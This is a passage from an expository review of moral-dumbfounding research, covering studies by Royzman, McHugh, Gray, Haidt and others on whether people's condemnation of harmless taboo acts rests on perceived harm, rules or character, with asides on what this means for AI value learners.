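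They also object that the final interviews put pressure on people to be consistent. Royzman and colleagues had blamed dumbfounding on social pressure, but they reduced their own count of dumbfounded people from four to one by pointing out people's inconsistencies and inviting them to revise their answers. The objection seems fair, though it applies less to the man who had only been reporting what society thinks. He didn't change his mind, and it would be a mistake to count him as dumbfounded, however the researchers learned what he had meant.

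The two sides also disagree about statistics. Royzman and colleagues reported that one case in 53 doesn't differ significantly from none. McHugh and colleagues answered that four cases, the original count, do differ significantly from none (p = 0.04). Neither result settles much, because a single real case is enough to show that dumbfounding happens. The important question is how often it happens, and 53 people are too few to answer it. One case in 53 is compatible with a true rate of anything from almost zero to about 10%.

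McHugh and colleagues proposed a stricter test for crediting someone with a reason. The person must *articulate* it, meaning mention it unprompted, and *endorse* it when asked. For harm, the person must also *apply* it consistently to other cases. The researchers used this test in three online studies, two with about 110 people each and one with 502. Participants chose between the two statements about moral norms, read about Julie and Mark, rated their behaviour, and typed a reason. They then saw the usual counterarguments and critical slide and completed the credulity check. In the second and third studies, participants also answered three questions about harm in general: how they would rate two people who do something that could harm either of them, whether boxing is wrong, and whether contact sports such as rugby are wrong.

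A stricter test for having a reason excludes fewer participants. The table shows how many of the participants remaining under each rule admitted to having no reason.

| Participants set aside | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 of 110 | 21 of 111 | 88 of 502 |
| Those who endorsed harm or the norm as a reason | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 84 |
| Those who endorsed a reason and had typed it | 8 of 52 | 9 of 61 | 52 of 294 |
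| The same, but harm counts only if also applied consistently | not tested | 10 of 73 | 69 of 345 |

Royzman and colleagues' rule removed nearly all the dumbfounding, as it had in their own study. Under the stricter test, between 14% and 20% of the remaining participants were dumbfounded. McHugh and colleagues conclude that dumbfounding is real but less common than early reports suggested.

To show that their test is better, they looked at participants who had answered that there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did. These people didn't condemn the siblings, so a rule that credits them with a reason for condemnation is mistaken. The endorsement rule made this mistake for 12 of 22 such people in the first study, 20 of 36 in the second, and 66 of 125 in the third. Requiring people to have typed the reason as well reduced the errors to 1, 3 and 7.

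This shows that a person can expect harm without condemning the act, but expected harm may still contribute to other people's condemnation. Similarly, many people smoke despite believing that it causes cancer, but others may have quit because of the risk.

The test of whether people apply a reason is even harder to accept. Only one of the 111 participants in the second study applied the harm principle consistently, probably because almost nobody holds it in the form that McHugh and colleagues used. They stated it as a ban on any activity in which harm may occur, which would rule out boxing, rugby and presumably driving. Someone can think that it's fine for boxers to risk a broken nose in a sport they have trained for, but that a brother and sister shouldn't risk their relationship for an evening's fun. McHugh and colleagues allow that people may hold narrower harm principles like this. In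 *Just wrong?*, they nevertheless claimed this research had shown that the harm principle can't adequately explain dumbfounding, while granting that implicit perceptions of harm might fit their results. Their claim about the harm principle holds only for the sweeping version they tested.

Asking people to type a reason is a better test, because they do so before anyone has argued with them or suggested an answer. But it assumes that people can put their reasons into words, which is in dispute. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, a paper on how people learn to sort acts into right and wrong, notes that people seldom discuss taboo subjects. They hear that incest is wrong, perhaps pull a face, and change the subject, so they get little practice in explaining why. Someone with so little practice could easily expect the siblings to suffer but fail to write it down. The harm-belief reading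 includes unstated beliefs, so a test that requires people to state their beliefs can't rule it out.

### Condemnation with and without an available reason

The counts published by both research teams allow a more direct comparison. If believing in harm or in an inviolable norm were unrelated to condemning Julie and Mark, people with and without such beliefs would condemn them equally often. The table shows how many participants condemned the siblings among those who endorsed at least one of the two reasons and among those who endorsed neither. The figures for McHugh and colleagues combine their three studies and count anyone who chose an answer beginning "It's wrong" on the critical slide as condemning the siblings.

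| Study | Endorsed at least one reason | Endorsed neither |
|---|---|---|
| Royzman and colleagues | 32 of 39 (82%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| McHugh and colleagues | 507 of 605 (84%) | 33 of 118 (28%) |

The results are almost identical, although one sample was 53 psychology students and the other was 723 people, most of them online workers. Condemnation is about three times as common among people who endorse a reason for it. This is the best evidence for Royzman and colleagues in either set of studies, and it comes largely from their critics' data. But it is a correlation, so the verdict may produce the belief, or something else, such as a conservative upbringing, may produce both. The counts also don't separate people who expected harm from people who objected to breaking a norm, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to expecting harm.

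In the same data, 129 people across the three studies admitted that they had no reason for their verdict, but 118 of them (91%) endorsed at least one of the two reasons elsewhere in the questionnaire. They did so on a computer, with no interviewer to please. So for most people, "I can't think of a reason" doesn't mean that they hold no belief that would support their verdict. Royzman and colleagues were right about this. It is the most important finding for a value learner, which might otherwise treat the admission as proof that no such belief exists.

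But interview pressure can't fully explain the admissions, since people also made them without an interviewer. A written question can also put some pressure on people. The critical slide opens with the claim that the siblings' behaviour harmed nobody, and a participant may take this as an instruction to leave harm out of the answer. Even so, among people who condemned the siblings, 23% of those who endorsed either reason admitted having none, compared with 33% of those who endorsed neither, a difference that could be due to chance. If the admissions came mainly from people suppressing a reason they held, we would expect the first group to admit this more often.

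Neither harm nor the norm explains every condemnation. Thirty-three of the 723 participants condemned the siblings while accepting both of the story's assurances and agreeing that breaking a norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Eleven of them admitted to having no reason. They make up 1.5% of the sample, close to the 1.9% that Royzman and colleagues found. Some of the eleven may have clicked carelessly, as a few people in any online survey do, and others may have had reasons that the questionnaire didn't ask about. But eleven people are harder to dismiss than one, and McHugh and colleagues didn't keep interviewing them until they changed their answers.

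A learner's designer could therefore expect most people who condemn Julie and Mark to hold a belief that supports the condemnation, and a small number to hold none that these questions can detect. The exact proportions shouldn't be assumed to hold for other acts, because both groups of researchers applied the credulity check only to incest between siblings. People may find it easier to believe that nobody suffers when a woman cuts up an old flag.

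### Why an act can be wrong although nothing went wrong

Some people may accept every word of the story and still object to the harm Julie and Mark risked. A drunk driver who gets home safely has hurt nobody, but most people still think he did wrong. He risked killing someone when he started the car, and his safe arrival doesn't change that.

The stipulation that the act was harmless describes only its outcome. When Julie and Mark decided to have sex, they didn't know that they would enjoy it, have no regrets, and feel closer afterwards. They risked their relationship as brother and sister because sex seemed interesting and fun. An interviewer who replies that no harm occurred answers an objection about actual harm but not one about risk, just as a reckless driver can't defend himself by pointing out that he got home.

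In the interviews by Royzman and colleagues, 12 of the 21 students who condemned the siblings chose the statement that the act *could have* harmed them emotionally, making it the most popular reason on the list. Ten chose the statement that the act *will* harm them.

A series of online experiments with American adults examined perceived risk more closely. In the first, 238 people read about Jennifer, who eats part of a donated body, and a milder version of the Julie and Mark story, in which the two are first cousins instead of siblings. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that the behaviour could have had harmful consequences, and then how wrong it was. Those who thought harm more likely also tended to think the behaviour more wrong, with a correlation of 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for Jennifer (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In two further experiments, with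 about 200 people each, the correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.63 across six stories, including four new ones about acts such as adult siblings kissing.

Those two experiments also measured disgust, by asking people how disgusted they felt while reading. In five of the six stories, disgust was more closely related to condemnation than risk was. For the cousins, the correlations were 0.80 for disgust and 0.61 for risk. Royzman and colleagues found the reverse when they asked about nausea, so the evidence as a whole doesn't show that expected harm matters but disgust doesn't. People who saw more risk also felt more disgusted, which makes the two hard to separate.

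The last experiment tested whether thinking about risk changes people's moral judgment. It randomly assigned 636 people to read one of the two stories, followed by three ways events could have gone differently. Half read about harmful alternatives, such as the cousins' contraception failing or their family finding out. The other half read about neutral ones, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. Participants then rated how wrong the behaviour was.

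| Story | After neutral alternatives | After harmful alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Julie and Mark (as cousins) | 4.57 | 5.04 |
| Jennifer | 6.11 | 6.46 |

People were randomly assigned to the lists, so either the reminders of possible harm caused the differences or the differences are due to chance (p = 0.04 for the cousins and 0.01 for Jennifer). This suggests that risk can affect these judgments. But the effects are small, less than half a point on a seven-point scale, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the condemnation is based on risk when people aren't reminded of it. People who read only about neutral alternatives may already have had the dangers in mind, or they may have condemned the act for some other reason. The reminders could also have worked partly by making the stories more disgusting, which this experiment didn't measure.

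Risk can't be a sufficient reason to condemn an act, because sober drivers also put other people in some danger and nobody condemns them for it. People seem to weigh how likely and how serious the harm is against what the actor stands to gain, and they may disagree about all three. Two people can agree that nothing bad happened to Julie and Mark, and even that the chance of it was small, and still reach different verdicts because one thinks curiosity was a poor reason to risk any harm to their family.

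The credulity check misses such people. Its questions are about whether the siblings' relationship will suffer and whether there will be bad consequences, so someone can say they believe the story and still think the siblings were reckless. The choice between the two statements about norms doesn't help either. Under one, an act is wrong only if it harms somebody, and under the other it is wrong regardless of harm, so neither expresses the view that an act is wrong because it was dangerous. Some of the 33 people who condemned Julie and Mark while endorsing neither reason may have been thinking of the risk.

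Whether people accept that the act was harmless matters more for a system that advises people than for a psychologist. The stories report the outcome, but someone who asks for advice hasn't acted yet, so the outcome is unknown. If a rater condemned Julie and Mark because of what could have happened, her objection applies fully to two siblings who are still deciding. A learner that treated her verdict as condemnation of a harmless act, because the story ended well, would have no reason to warn those siblings about the risks.

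## Whether people see a victim automatically

In the studies described so far, people had time to think before they said whether Julie and Mark would suffer. Kurt Gray's psychology group at the University of North Carolina believes people see harm much sooner, as part of seeing an act as wrong. If so, the interviewer's assurance that nobody got hurt contradicts something the participant has already perceived.

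*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018) begins with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." "Gish" isn't a word, so readers can't have learned a rule against it, but they still think the man did something immoral. Schein and Gray think readers respond to the structure of the event, in which somebody acts on purpose and somebody vulnerable suffers.

### The agent and the victim

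The theory of dyadic morality holds that people judge acts by comparing them with a mental template of two minds, an agent who acts intentionally and a patient who is acted upon. The theory defines harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient. The more closely an act resembles this template, the worse it should seem. Child abuse fits it almost perfectly. Accidents fit less well because nobody intends the damage, and graffiti on concrete fits less well because concrete can't suffer.

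Schein and Gray call this matching dyadic comparison. They also describe the reverse process, dyadic completion, in which people perceive a victim because an act already seems wrong, even when no victim is obvious. A reader who recoils from Julie and Mark's night sees two agents and nobody who got hurt, so she comes to see one of the siblings, or their parents, as the victim. The two processes can reinforce each other, since seeing an act as harmful makes it seem more wrong, which in turn makes it seem more harmful.

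In the theory, condemnation requires a broken norm and a negative feeling as well as harm. A man who spits in his own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but few people would blame or punish him. Schein and Gray say this is because he harms nobody.

Gray, MacCormack and colleagues, in *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, compare seeing harm in incest to being afraid of flying. A passenger can know that flying is safer than driving and still be afraid. Likewise, a reader can understand the whole story and still sense that the siblings are in danger, because incest nearly always does harm in real life. This comparison makes the harm-belief reading harder to distinguish from the error reading. A nervous passenger who knows the statistics would usually like to lose her fear, and might be annoyed if a travel agent booked her on a train because of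 it.

### Victims under time pressure

Haidt and Gray should expect different answers from people in a hurry. Haidt thinks people invent harm afterwards to defend a verdict. That takes effort, so people with little time should report less harm. If people see harm automatically, as Gray thinks, haste shouldn't reduce the harm they report. It might even increase it, because people have to think to notice that a story rules out harm.

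Gray, Schein and Ward tested this in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014). In the first of five studies, participants judged whether supposedly victimless acts had a victim, and those who had to answer quickly saw more victims than those who could take their time. In the other studies, which measured harm less directly, thinking about such acts brought ideas of harm to mind and made people perceive more suffering. Schein and Gray conclude that people need effort to judge an act harmless, but not to judge it harmful. This would help explain why the students Royzman and colleagues interviewed still expected harm after a speech designed to rule it out.

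These results count against the idea that people deliberately search for a victim to justify their verdict. But they don't show that people perceived the harm before they reached the verdict. Dyadic completion, which the studies set out to demonstrate, starts with an act that already seems wrong and ends with a victim, and both steps could happen within a second. Gray and colleagues also cite evidence that the brain processes harm in moral violations in under 200 milliseconds, but recognising harm quickly is different from supplying harm that a story leaves out.

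Time pressure may also make people less careful about which question they are answering. Someone with a few seconds to rate an act she finds repulsive may rate it badly on any quality, including how ugly or unhygienic it is. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that time pressure raises ratings of harm more than ratings of other bad qualities.

### The presumption of harm

Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Anger, disgust and presumption of harm in reaction to taboo breaking behaviours*. They use "presumption of harm" for cases where people report harm to others though the story describes none.

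In their first experiment, 94 psychology students at the University of Kent read about necrophilia, consensual incest, and someone eating a steak grown from human cells. Each story had one version in which nobody suffered, one in which the main character did, and one in which somebody else did. The students rated the effect on other people from 1 (much more benefit than harm) to 9 (much more harm than benefit). When nobody suffered in the story, the average rating was 6.07, about one point to the harmful side of the midpoint. Angrier students saw more harm, but disgust made no difference to the ratings once the researchers took anger into account.

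Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla think that people get angry first and then look for a harm that would justify their anger. The mere mention of cannibalism or incest can make people angry because they mostly hear of it in cases where someone really was wronged. If looking for a harm takes effort, a second mental task should disrupt it. In the next two experiments, students had to remember either a seven-digit number or just the number 1 while they judged a scientist who either did or didn't eat human flesh.

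The taboo act didn't significantly increase the actual harm that students saw in either experiment, which is a problem for Gray's theory. But when the story described no harm, the taboo act made students more likely to think the scientist had violated somebody's rights. In the last experiment, the average rating for this was 3.45 out of 9 when she ate human flesh and 2.56 when she didn't, both below the middle of the scale.

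Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla report that this increase appeared only among students with the easy number, and that the long number left anger, disgust and condemnation unchanged. They infer that people add the harm afterwards, since condemnation was just as strong without it. The evidence for this is shaky. In the second experiment, with 182 usable participants, the increase was significant only with the easy number, but a direct test found no significant effect of the memory task on the increase (p = 0.78). In the third, with 95, that test was significant, but one sentence in the results says the increase occurred among students with the *long* number. This is probably a slip, since the abstract and discussion say the reverse. If the sentence were correct, the result would favour Gray.

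The two teams also asked different questions. People may see a victim immediately but need a moment to work out whose rights a scientist could violate by eating human flesh in private. Calling something a violation of rights is also already a moral judgment, so the answer may repeat the verdict rather than give a reason for it.

### Harm and disgust

Haidt's account treats disgust as a main source of moral condemnation, so Gray's group has tried to show that disgust leads to condemnation through perceived harm. In *Harm Mediates the Disgust–Immorality Link* (2016), Schein, Ritter and Gray found that the link between disgust and condemnation shrank, and in many cases disappeared, when they controlled for perceived harm. They conclude that disgusting acts seem immoral when they also seem harmful.

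This kind of analysis can't establish whether people saw harm before or after they condemned the act. Suppose disgust and condemnation correlate at 0.5, and people who condemn an act then report harm to match, so that condemnation and reported harm correlate at 0.9. Disgust and reported harm will then correlate at 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If a researcher holds reported harm constant, the correlation between disgust and condemnation falls from 0.5 to about 0.24. Harm appears to explain about half of the link, although in this example it had no influence on anyone's verdict.

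Gray and colleagues later ran a drug experiment, which gives better causal evidence, but about the role of feelings rather than harm. They gave healthy young adults either a placebo or propranolol, a beta-blocker that dampens bodily arousal. The participants then judged everyday wrongs such as lying and unusual ones such as sex with a corpse. The drug didn't directly change their moral judgments, only how strongly ratings of disgustingness predicted condemnation of the unusual acts. Perceived harm predicted condemnation of both kinds of act, while disgustingness mattered especially for the unusual ones, which include incest between siblings. Disgust may therefore matter more in judgments of Julie and Mark than in judgments of most wrongs, even according to evidence from Gray's own group.

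Impurity may also explain some condemnation that harm does not. In *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, ratings of harm and of impurity each predicted how wrong people thought an act was, and impurity mattered more when the act affected only the person who did it.

### Which comes first

Schein and Gray accept that perceiving harm can lead people to condemn an act, and that condemning an act can lead them to perceive harm. The dispute is over how much of the harm people see in harmless taboo scenarios results from their condemnation.

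People who condemn supposedly victimless acts often name a victim, as DeScioli, Gilbert and Kurzban discuss in *Indelible Victims and Persistent Punishers in Moral Cognition* (2012). Gray's theory predicts this, but so does a theory in which victims play no part in the judgment. DeScioli and Kurzban (2013) propose that condemnation helps bystanders to a conflict choose the same side as one another. They can do so by considering the kind of act someone committed, such as theft or deception, even if that person is their own brother. Someone who has condemned an act on this basis still has to persuade others, and a victim would help her do that, so she has a motive to invent one.

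Other evidence suggests that moral judgments can change what people take to be the facts. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) calls theories of this type "biased information models". In experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, reviewed in *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026), people judged a side effect intentional if it harmed the environment but not if it helped it. If people's moral views can affect whether they see an intention, those views can presumably also affect whether they see a victim.

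Gray's group replies that the elements of a moral judgment have no fixed order. *The Prototype Model of Blame* compares judgment to a vortex that pulls these elements together towards a familiar pattern. That may well describe how people think, but it doesn't settle whether the verdict would change if the harm were gone.

The group also insists that people really see the harm they report. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they mention a Southern Baptist preacher who thanked them for recognising that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they thought it harmful. There is no reason to doubt his sincerity, but he could have formed his belief to fit his verdict, and he might not be able to tell.

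Historical cases sometimes make it clearer whether perceived harm or condemnation came first. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (2025) points out that most people regarded smoking as a personal choice and condemned it morally only after it became clear that secondhand smoke harms children. This suggests that the harm led them to condemn it. The article also cites Adam Clarke, who claimed in the 1800s that masturbation had been more disastrous for humanity than plague, war or smallpox, and it says that he thought masturbation immoral for this reason. But Christian moralists had condemned masturbation for centuries before Clarke, so he may have believed it was harmful because he already disapproved of it.

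### Harms that people don't condemn

Edward Royzman, whose credulity checks had supported the harm-belief reading, argued with Samuel Borislow in 2022 that perceived harm isn't enough to make an act seem wrong, because people don't condemn every intentional act that they expect to hurt someone. *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing* (Kürthy and Sousa, 2024) describes two of Royzman and Borislow's stories. In one, a boxer hits his opponent to win a competition. In the other, Jen leaves Greg to have more time for her career, knowing that he will be depressed. Participants agreed that the boxer and Jen had put their own interests first, but denied that they had done wrong. Royzman and Borislow concluded that no single template can explain when people judge a harmful act to be wrong.

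Schein and Gray can answer that their theory also requires a broken norm, and a legal punch doesn't break one. But if a norm determines whether a painful punch is wrong, the norm against incest may likewise explain most of the condemnation of Julie and Mark.

Kürthy and Sousa think harmful acts seem wrong when they seem unjust. In their main experiment, 888 Americans each read a fair or unfair version of one of four stories. The table shows how much the unfair version increased condemnation, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (everyone condemned the unfair version and nobody condemned the fair one).

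| Story | What made it unfair | Effect on condemnation |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | The boxer lands an illegal punch | 0.84 |
| Chess | An experienced player tricks a novice into a game | 0.81 |
| Break-up | Jen gives no explanation, though Greg was always considerate | 0.63 |
| Dismissal | A boss drops two hard-working employees for a slightly higher profit | 0.29 |

Someone got hurt in both versions of each story, so the presence of harm can't explain these differences. But the unfair versions also involved cheating, trickery and rudeness, which people may condemn without first thinking about injustice. Royzman and Borislow (2023) reply that some injustices don't seem wrong to people either. They defend the Database of Exemplars account, which they say explains both these exceptions and Kürthy and Sousa's results.

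People also blame others who have neither caused nor intended any harm. *Benefiting from misfortune* reports four studies in which participants blamed those who stood to gain from someone else's bad luck, for instance by betting that a natural disaster would happen. The researchers attribute this blame to the wicked desires participants saw in the person betting. A defender of the dyadic theory could reply that a person who seems to wish harm on the victims is close enough to the template.

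### How far "harm" can stretch

Critics have long objected to replies of this kind. An essay for SPSP defends moral foundations theory, which treats harm as one of at least five separate moral concerns, and accuses Gray's group of a "bait-and-switch". It is easy to show that people see harm in whatever they condemn if "harm" includes damage to groups, institutions and spiritual things, but much harder to show that nothing else leads them to condemn it. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) had objected that Gray's group seemed to make harm part of the meaning of immorality, so that no act could be morally offensive unless someone saw suffering in it.

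Schein and Gray count spiritual defilement as a form of damage, and future generations and the environment as possible victims. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* describes violations of purity as "higher-order harms", which people recognise only if they hold a particular worldview. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* objects that Schein and Gray's theory is too rigid because it defines moral situations by a set of necessary and sufficient conditions, although decades of research show that people sort things much more flexibly.

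A broad definition of harm is sometimes justified. Gray and colleagues give the example of Brahmins in India who condemn a son for eating chicken after his father's funeral. The Brahmins believe that eating meat interrupts the cleansing of "death pollution" and makes the father suffer eternally, so they have a definite victim in mind, even though an outsider might think the rule is about purity. Someone who stopped believing in the father's suffering might stop condemning the son.

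A person who says that incest defiles the soul may mean only that the siblings have done something forbidden. If so, no fact about the siblings could show that she is mistaken, because she has only restated her verdict. A value learner that recorded her statement as a belief that harm would follow would look for reassuring evidence that doesn't exist.

### Telling a driving belief from a fitted one

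A belief that an act is harmful drives a person's verdict if the verdict would weaken without that belief. The most direct test is to change the belief, but experimenters have found it much easier to add harm to a story than to remove it. When Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla added psychological harm to others, students judged the taboo acts more severely, which shows that harm can increase condemnation. To learn whether imagined harm also sustains condemnation, researchers would need convincing evidence that the act is harmless, such as a long-term study of real people, rather than another assurance from an interviewer. They would then have to check that participants' beliefs had changed before looking at their verdicts.

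The opposite experiment would change people's verdict but keep the facts the same. Researchers could tell people that an unfamiliar act is just wrong, without mentioning harm, and later ask whom it hurts. Schein and Gray's theory predicts that people will come to see a victim. That would show them fitting a belief to a verdict, but the belief might then start to support the verdict. The researchers would therefore also have to refute the belief and see whether people still condemned the act.

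If harm drives condemnation, condemnation should also vary with the amount of harm. Rottman and Young (2019) describe evidence that it often doesn't for purity violations. People think it much less wrong to imagine a harmful act in a fictional context than to do real harm, but they judge someone who imagines a purity violation almost as severely as someone who commits one. A tiny contaminant can also cause as much aversion as a large one. If people condemned two siblings for a single sexual fantasy about each other nearly as much as for having sex, expected damage to the relationship could hardly explain it.

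Researchers should also ask about foreseeable harm, not only the outcome. Kupfer et al. review evidence that some moral judgments depend on the harm a person expected to cause, while blame and punishment depend much more on what happened. In one experiment, described by Guglielmo, Jenny welds a piece of metal in a sculpture class. How wrong her action seemed depended on whether she thought it would burn her partner and whether she wanted it to, but hardly on whether the partner got burned. People who object to the risk that Julie and Mark took may be judging in the same way.

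If a belief causes someone's verdict, it should also affect her other answers. Someone who really thinks that Julie and Mark have damaged their relationship should expect them to avoid each other at family gatherings, and should be willing to bet on it. If she instead cites birth defects, then the parents' distress, then the siblings' feelings, and condemns the pair just as strongly each time, she is probably naming harms to justify a verdict she had already reached. But she could have held all three worries from the start, so it helps to ask her for a full list before anyone argues with her.

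## Condemnation that rests on rules, character or sacred things

People sometimes condemn an act while saying that it hurts nobody. Haidt and colleagues began looking for such people in 1989, because psychologists disagreed about what morality covers. Elliot Turiel held that people everywhere treat harm, injustice and violations of rights as moral matters, and see other rules, such as dress codes, as local conventions. Richard Shweder disagreed. He had found people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar who regarded rules about food and dress, including a rule that widows must not eat fish, as binding on everyone.

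Turiel and his colleagues replied that the rule against widows eating fish was about harm after all. People in Bhubaneswar believed that eating fish would stimulate a widow's sexual appetite, and that she would then act on it and offend her dead husband's spirit. To avoid the same objection, Haidt and colleagues asked participants after every story whether anyone was hurt.

### Rich and poor in three cities

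They interviewed 180 adults and 180 children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the prosperous south and Recife in the poor north-east. Half the participants in each city came from richer families and half from poorer ones. The richer adults were university students. The poorer adults included night-school pupils in Recife, maids and gardeners in Porto Alegre, and people passing a McDonald's in West Philadelphia. The participants heard the stories about the dog, the flag and the broken promise, and another about a brother and sister who kiss passionately in secret. The adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken from the supermarket, then cooks and eats it.

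To find out whether people thought an act was wrong everywhere, the interviewers described one country where people often do it and another where they never do, and asked whether both customs were OK. The table shows how often adults called one of the customs bad, first in all their answers and then only where they had said that nobody was hurt and that seeing the act would bother them.

| City | Poorer adults, all answers | Students, all answers | Poorer adults, harmless and bothersome | Students, harmless and bothersome |
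|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | 70% | 26% | 76% | 33% |
| Porto Alegre | 64% | 29% | 79% | 28% |
| Philadelphia | 63% | 14% | 60% | 10% |

Students in Philadelphia had more in common with students in Brazil than with their poorer neighbours. Class may not be the cause, since the richer and poorer participants also differed in many other ways. In Philadelphia, all the richer participants were white and all the poorer ones were Black. Most published research on dumbfounding has used students, who were the people in this study least likely to condemn a harmless act.

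The last two columns are good evidence for the terminal-value reading. The researchers counted an act as harmful if a participant mentioned any victim or possible victim, including the actor, so these columns leave out anyone who named a risk. The poorer adults still condemned most of the remaining acts. Some may have had a worry they didn't mention, but they had been asked directly about harm, and no interviewer had argued with them first.

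In 14% of all answers about these stories, participants said that the act was wrong everywhere but that nobody should stop or punish the actor. A value learner that combined the two judgments into one score would lose this distinction.

### Harm and being bothered as predictors

Haidt and colleagues also tested which question better predicted condemnation, whether anyone was hurt or whether seeing the act would bother the participant. They counted how often each answer agreed with the universal judgment. The answer about harm was the better predictor in the four mostly permissive groups (the students in all three cities and the richer children in Philadelphia), while the answer about being bothered was better in the seven groups that mostly condemned the acts. The researchers concluded that morality is closely tied to harm only in the permissive groups.

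This comparison is weaker than it looks, because two unrelated answers will sometimes agree. In the condemning groups, people called about 76% of the acts wrong everywhere and said that about 67% would bother them. If these answers were unrelated, they would still agree in 0.76 × 0.67 + 0.24 × 0.33 = 59% of cases. Participants named a victim in about 40% of cases, so chance agreement for harm is lower, at 45%.

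| Groups | Question | Agreement found | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four permissive groups | Is anyone hurt? | 66% | 58% |
| | Would it bother you? | 55% | 46% |
| Seven condemning groups | Is anyone hurt? | 56% | 45% |
| | Would it bother you? | 70% | 59% |

The chance figures are rough, because they use the average for all children where figures for each group weren't published. But each question seems to have done better than chance by about the same amount, 8 to 11 points, in both kinds of group. The apparent switch from harm to being bothered may therefore reflect only how often people in each group condemned anything. The condemnation of acts that people had called harmless is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on this comparison.

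### When "It's just wrong" is a complete answer

When the interviewers asked for reasons, some people restated the rule the actor had broken: "Because you're not supposed to cut up the flag." Among adults, such answers made up 11% to 21% of the reasons given by the poorer groups and 4% to 6% of those given by students. A dumbfounding interview could count such answers as unsupported declarations.

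People often justify a verdict by citing a rule. Most people would say Mark shouldn't have broken his promise to Paul because breaking promises is wrong, and most listeners would accept that as a reason. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark can likewise argue that incest is wrong, this was incest, and so this was wrong. The argument is valid, but it sounds empty because the rule and the verdict use almost the same words. An interviewer who wants a further reason is asking why the rule holds, which is a different question from why this act was wrong.

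Royzman and colleagues found some evidence that people who just say "It's immoral" mean that the act breaks a moral rule. In their interviews, six students first gave declarations of this kind, and all six explained, when asked to elaborate, that the act broke a moral rule or code. In the later survey of 53 students, those who wrote such declarations were more likely to say, four weeks afterwards, that breaking a moral norm for fun is inherently wrong even if it harms nobody (p = 0.009).

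Altogether, 42% of the 53 students chose that statement. When Royzman and colleagues asked those who did for a further reason, 70.8% of the answers appealed to bad consequences for people in general, so the choice may not support the terminal-value reading as clearly as it seems to. The researchers suggest that few students may be "deontologists all the way down", with rules that rest on nothing but duty.

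Such students resemble a driver who stops at a red light on an empty road at night. She knows that driving on would hurt nobody, but thinks people should keep to the rule because of what would happen if they all made exceptions. Evidence that the light serves no purpose at any hour might change her mind, but being told again that the road is empty won't. If the students' objection to incest works like this, it depends on a belief about what the rule does for everyone, so it isn't terminal, even though it doesn't depend on harm to Julie and Mark.

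Assuring people that one family's act was harmless therefore won't show a value learner whether their rule is terminal or held for its general effects, because either kind of rule forbids the harmless case. The learner would have to ask about a world in which the rule did no good. People may find such a world hard to imagine, for the same reason they find it hard to believe that the night in the cabin was harmless.

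The 70.8% may also overstate how many rules rest on consequences. A person with a terminal value has no further reason to offer, so asking her for one puts her in the same position as the dumbfounded participants. She may mention the effects on society only because that sounds like a proper answer.

### Faulting the person

In *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Stupefaction* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Jacobson criticised the dumbfounding research. As Royzman and colleagues report his argument, people can condemn the acts in these stories from almost any standpoint in Western moral philosophy, most of which don't require that anyone got hurt. He called the contraception a "red herring" because he thought the real danger was that Julie and Mark would ruin their relationship as brother and sister. Someone could therefore call them reckless even though the night ended well. People can also object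 to the incest itself because it breaks a moral rule, or to the character of people who would do this for fun. Participants in earlier studies by Royzman and his colleagues had described the siblings as "impulsive" and "irresponsible".

People may also object that Jennifer treats a dead person as meat. This may be a terminal objection about respect for the dead, but it may also involve an unspoken belief that the dead person is a victim. Royzman and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologist Jesse Bering in which students read about a man who had just died in a car crash. Even some students who believed that the mind ends at death said the man knew he was dead. Such people might feel that Jennifer wrongs the donor but be embarrassed to tell an interviewer so.

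Uhlmann and Zhu, in *Acts, Persons, and Intuitions*, tested whether people judge the actor more harshly than the act. Their participants rated a harmless but offensive act as less immoral than a harmful one, yet thought the harmless act revealed more about the actor's bad character. They also had more trouble justifying their verdict on the harmless act. In a review of such findings, Uhlmann et al. (2015) argue that some acts provoke especially strong reactions because people think they reveal a lot about someone's character.

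Judgments of character could explain part of the dumbfounding. Someone asked what was wrong with eating the dog may find nothing wrong with the act itself, but be troubled that the family could do it so calmly on the day their pet died. The interviewer's assurances concern only the meal, so they don't improve her opinion of the family. A learner could test for this by changing the family's reasons for eating the dog. If people stop condemning the family when it has nothing else to eat, they were objecting to a lack of feeling rather than to the act itself.

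Strangeness may account for some of the difference between how people judge acts and how they judge character. *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, by Sweetman and McManus, reports that Gray and Keeney (2015) found the impure acts in such studies tend to be weirder than the harmful ones. An act's weirdness predicted judgments of character better than whether the act was impure or harmful. People may distrust someone who does something very unusual, even if the act violates none of their values. If so, a learner that treats their distrust as a moral verdict will penalise harmless eccentrics.

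### Acts committed by accident

Accidents help separate objections to the act from objections to the actor. A man who sleeps with a woman without knowing she is his sister has shown neither recklessness nor bad character. If people still think he did wrong, something about the act itself must bother them.

Young and Saxe (2011), in *When ignorance is no excuse*, asked 241 people online to judge one story each. The harmful acts were poisoning someone and serving a guest food he was allergic to, and the others were sex with a sibling or parent and consuming dog meat or urine. In each story, the actor did this either knowingly or unknowingly. The table shows average ratings from 1 (not at all morally wrong) to 7 (very morally wrong).

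| Act | Done knowingly | Done by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Harming someone | 6.68 | 2.05 |
| Incest | 6.03 | 4.24 |
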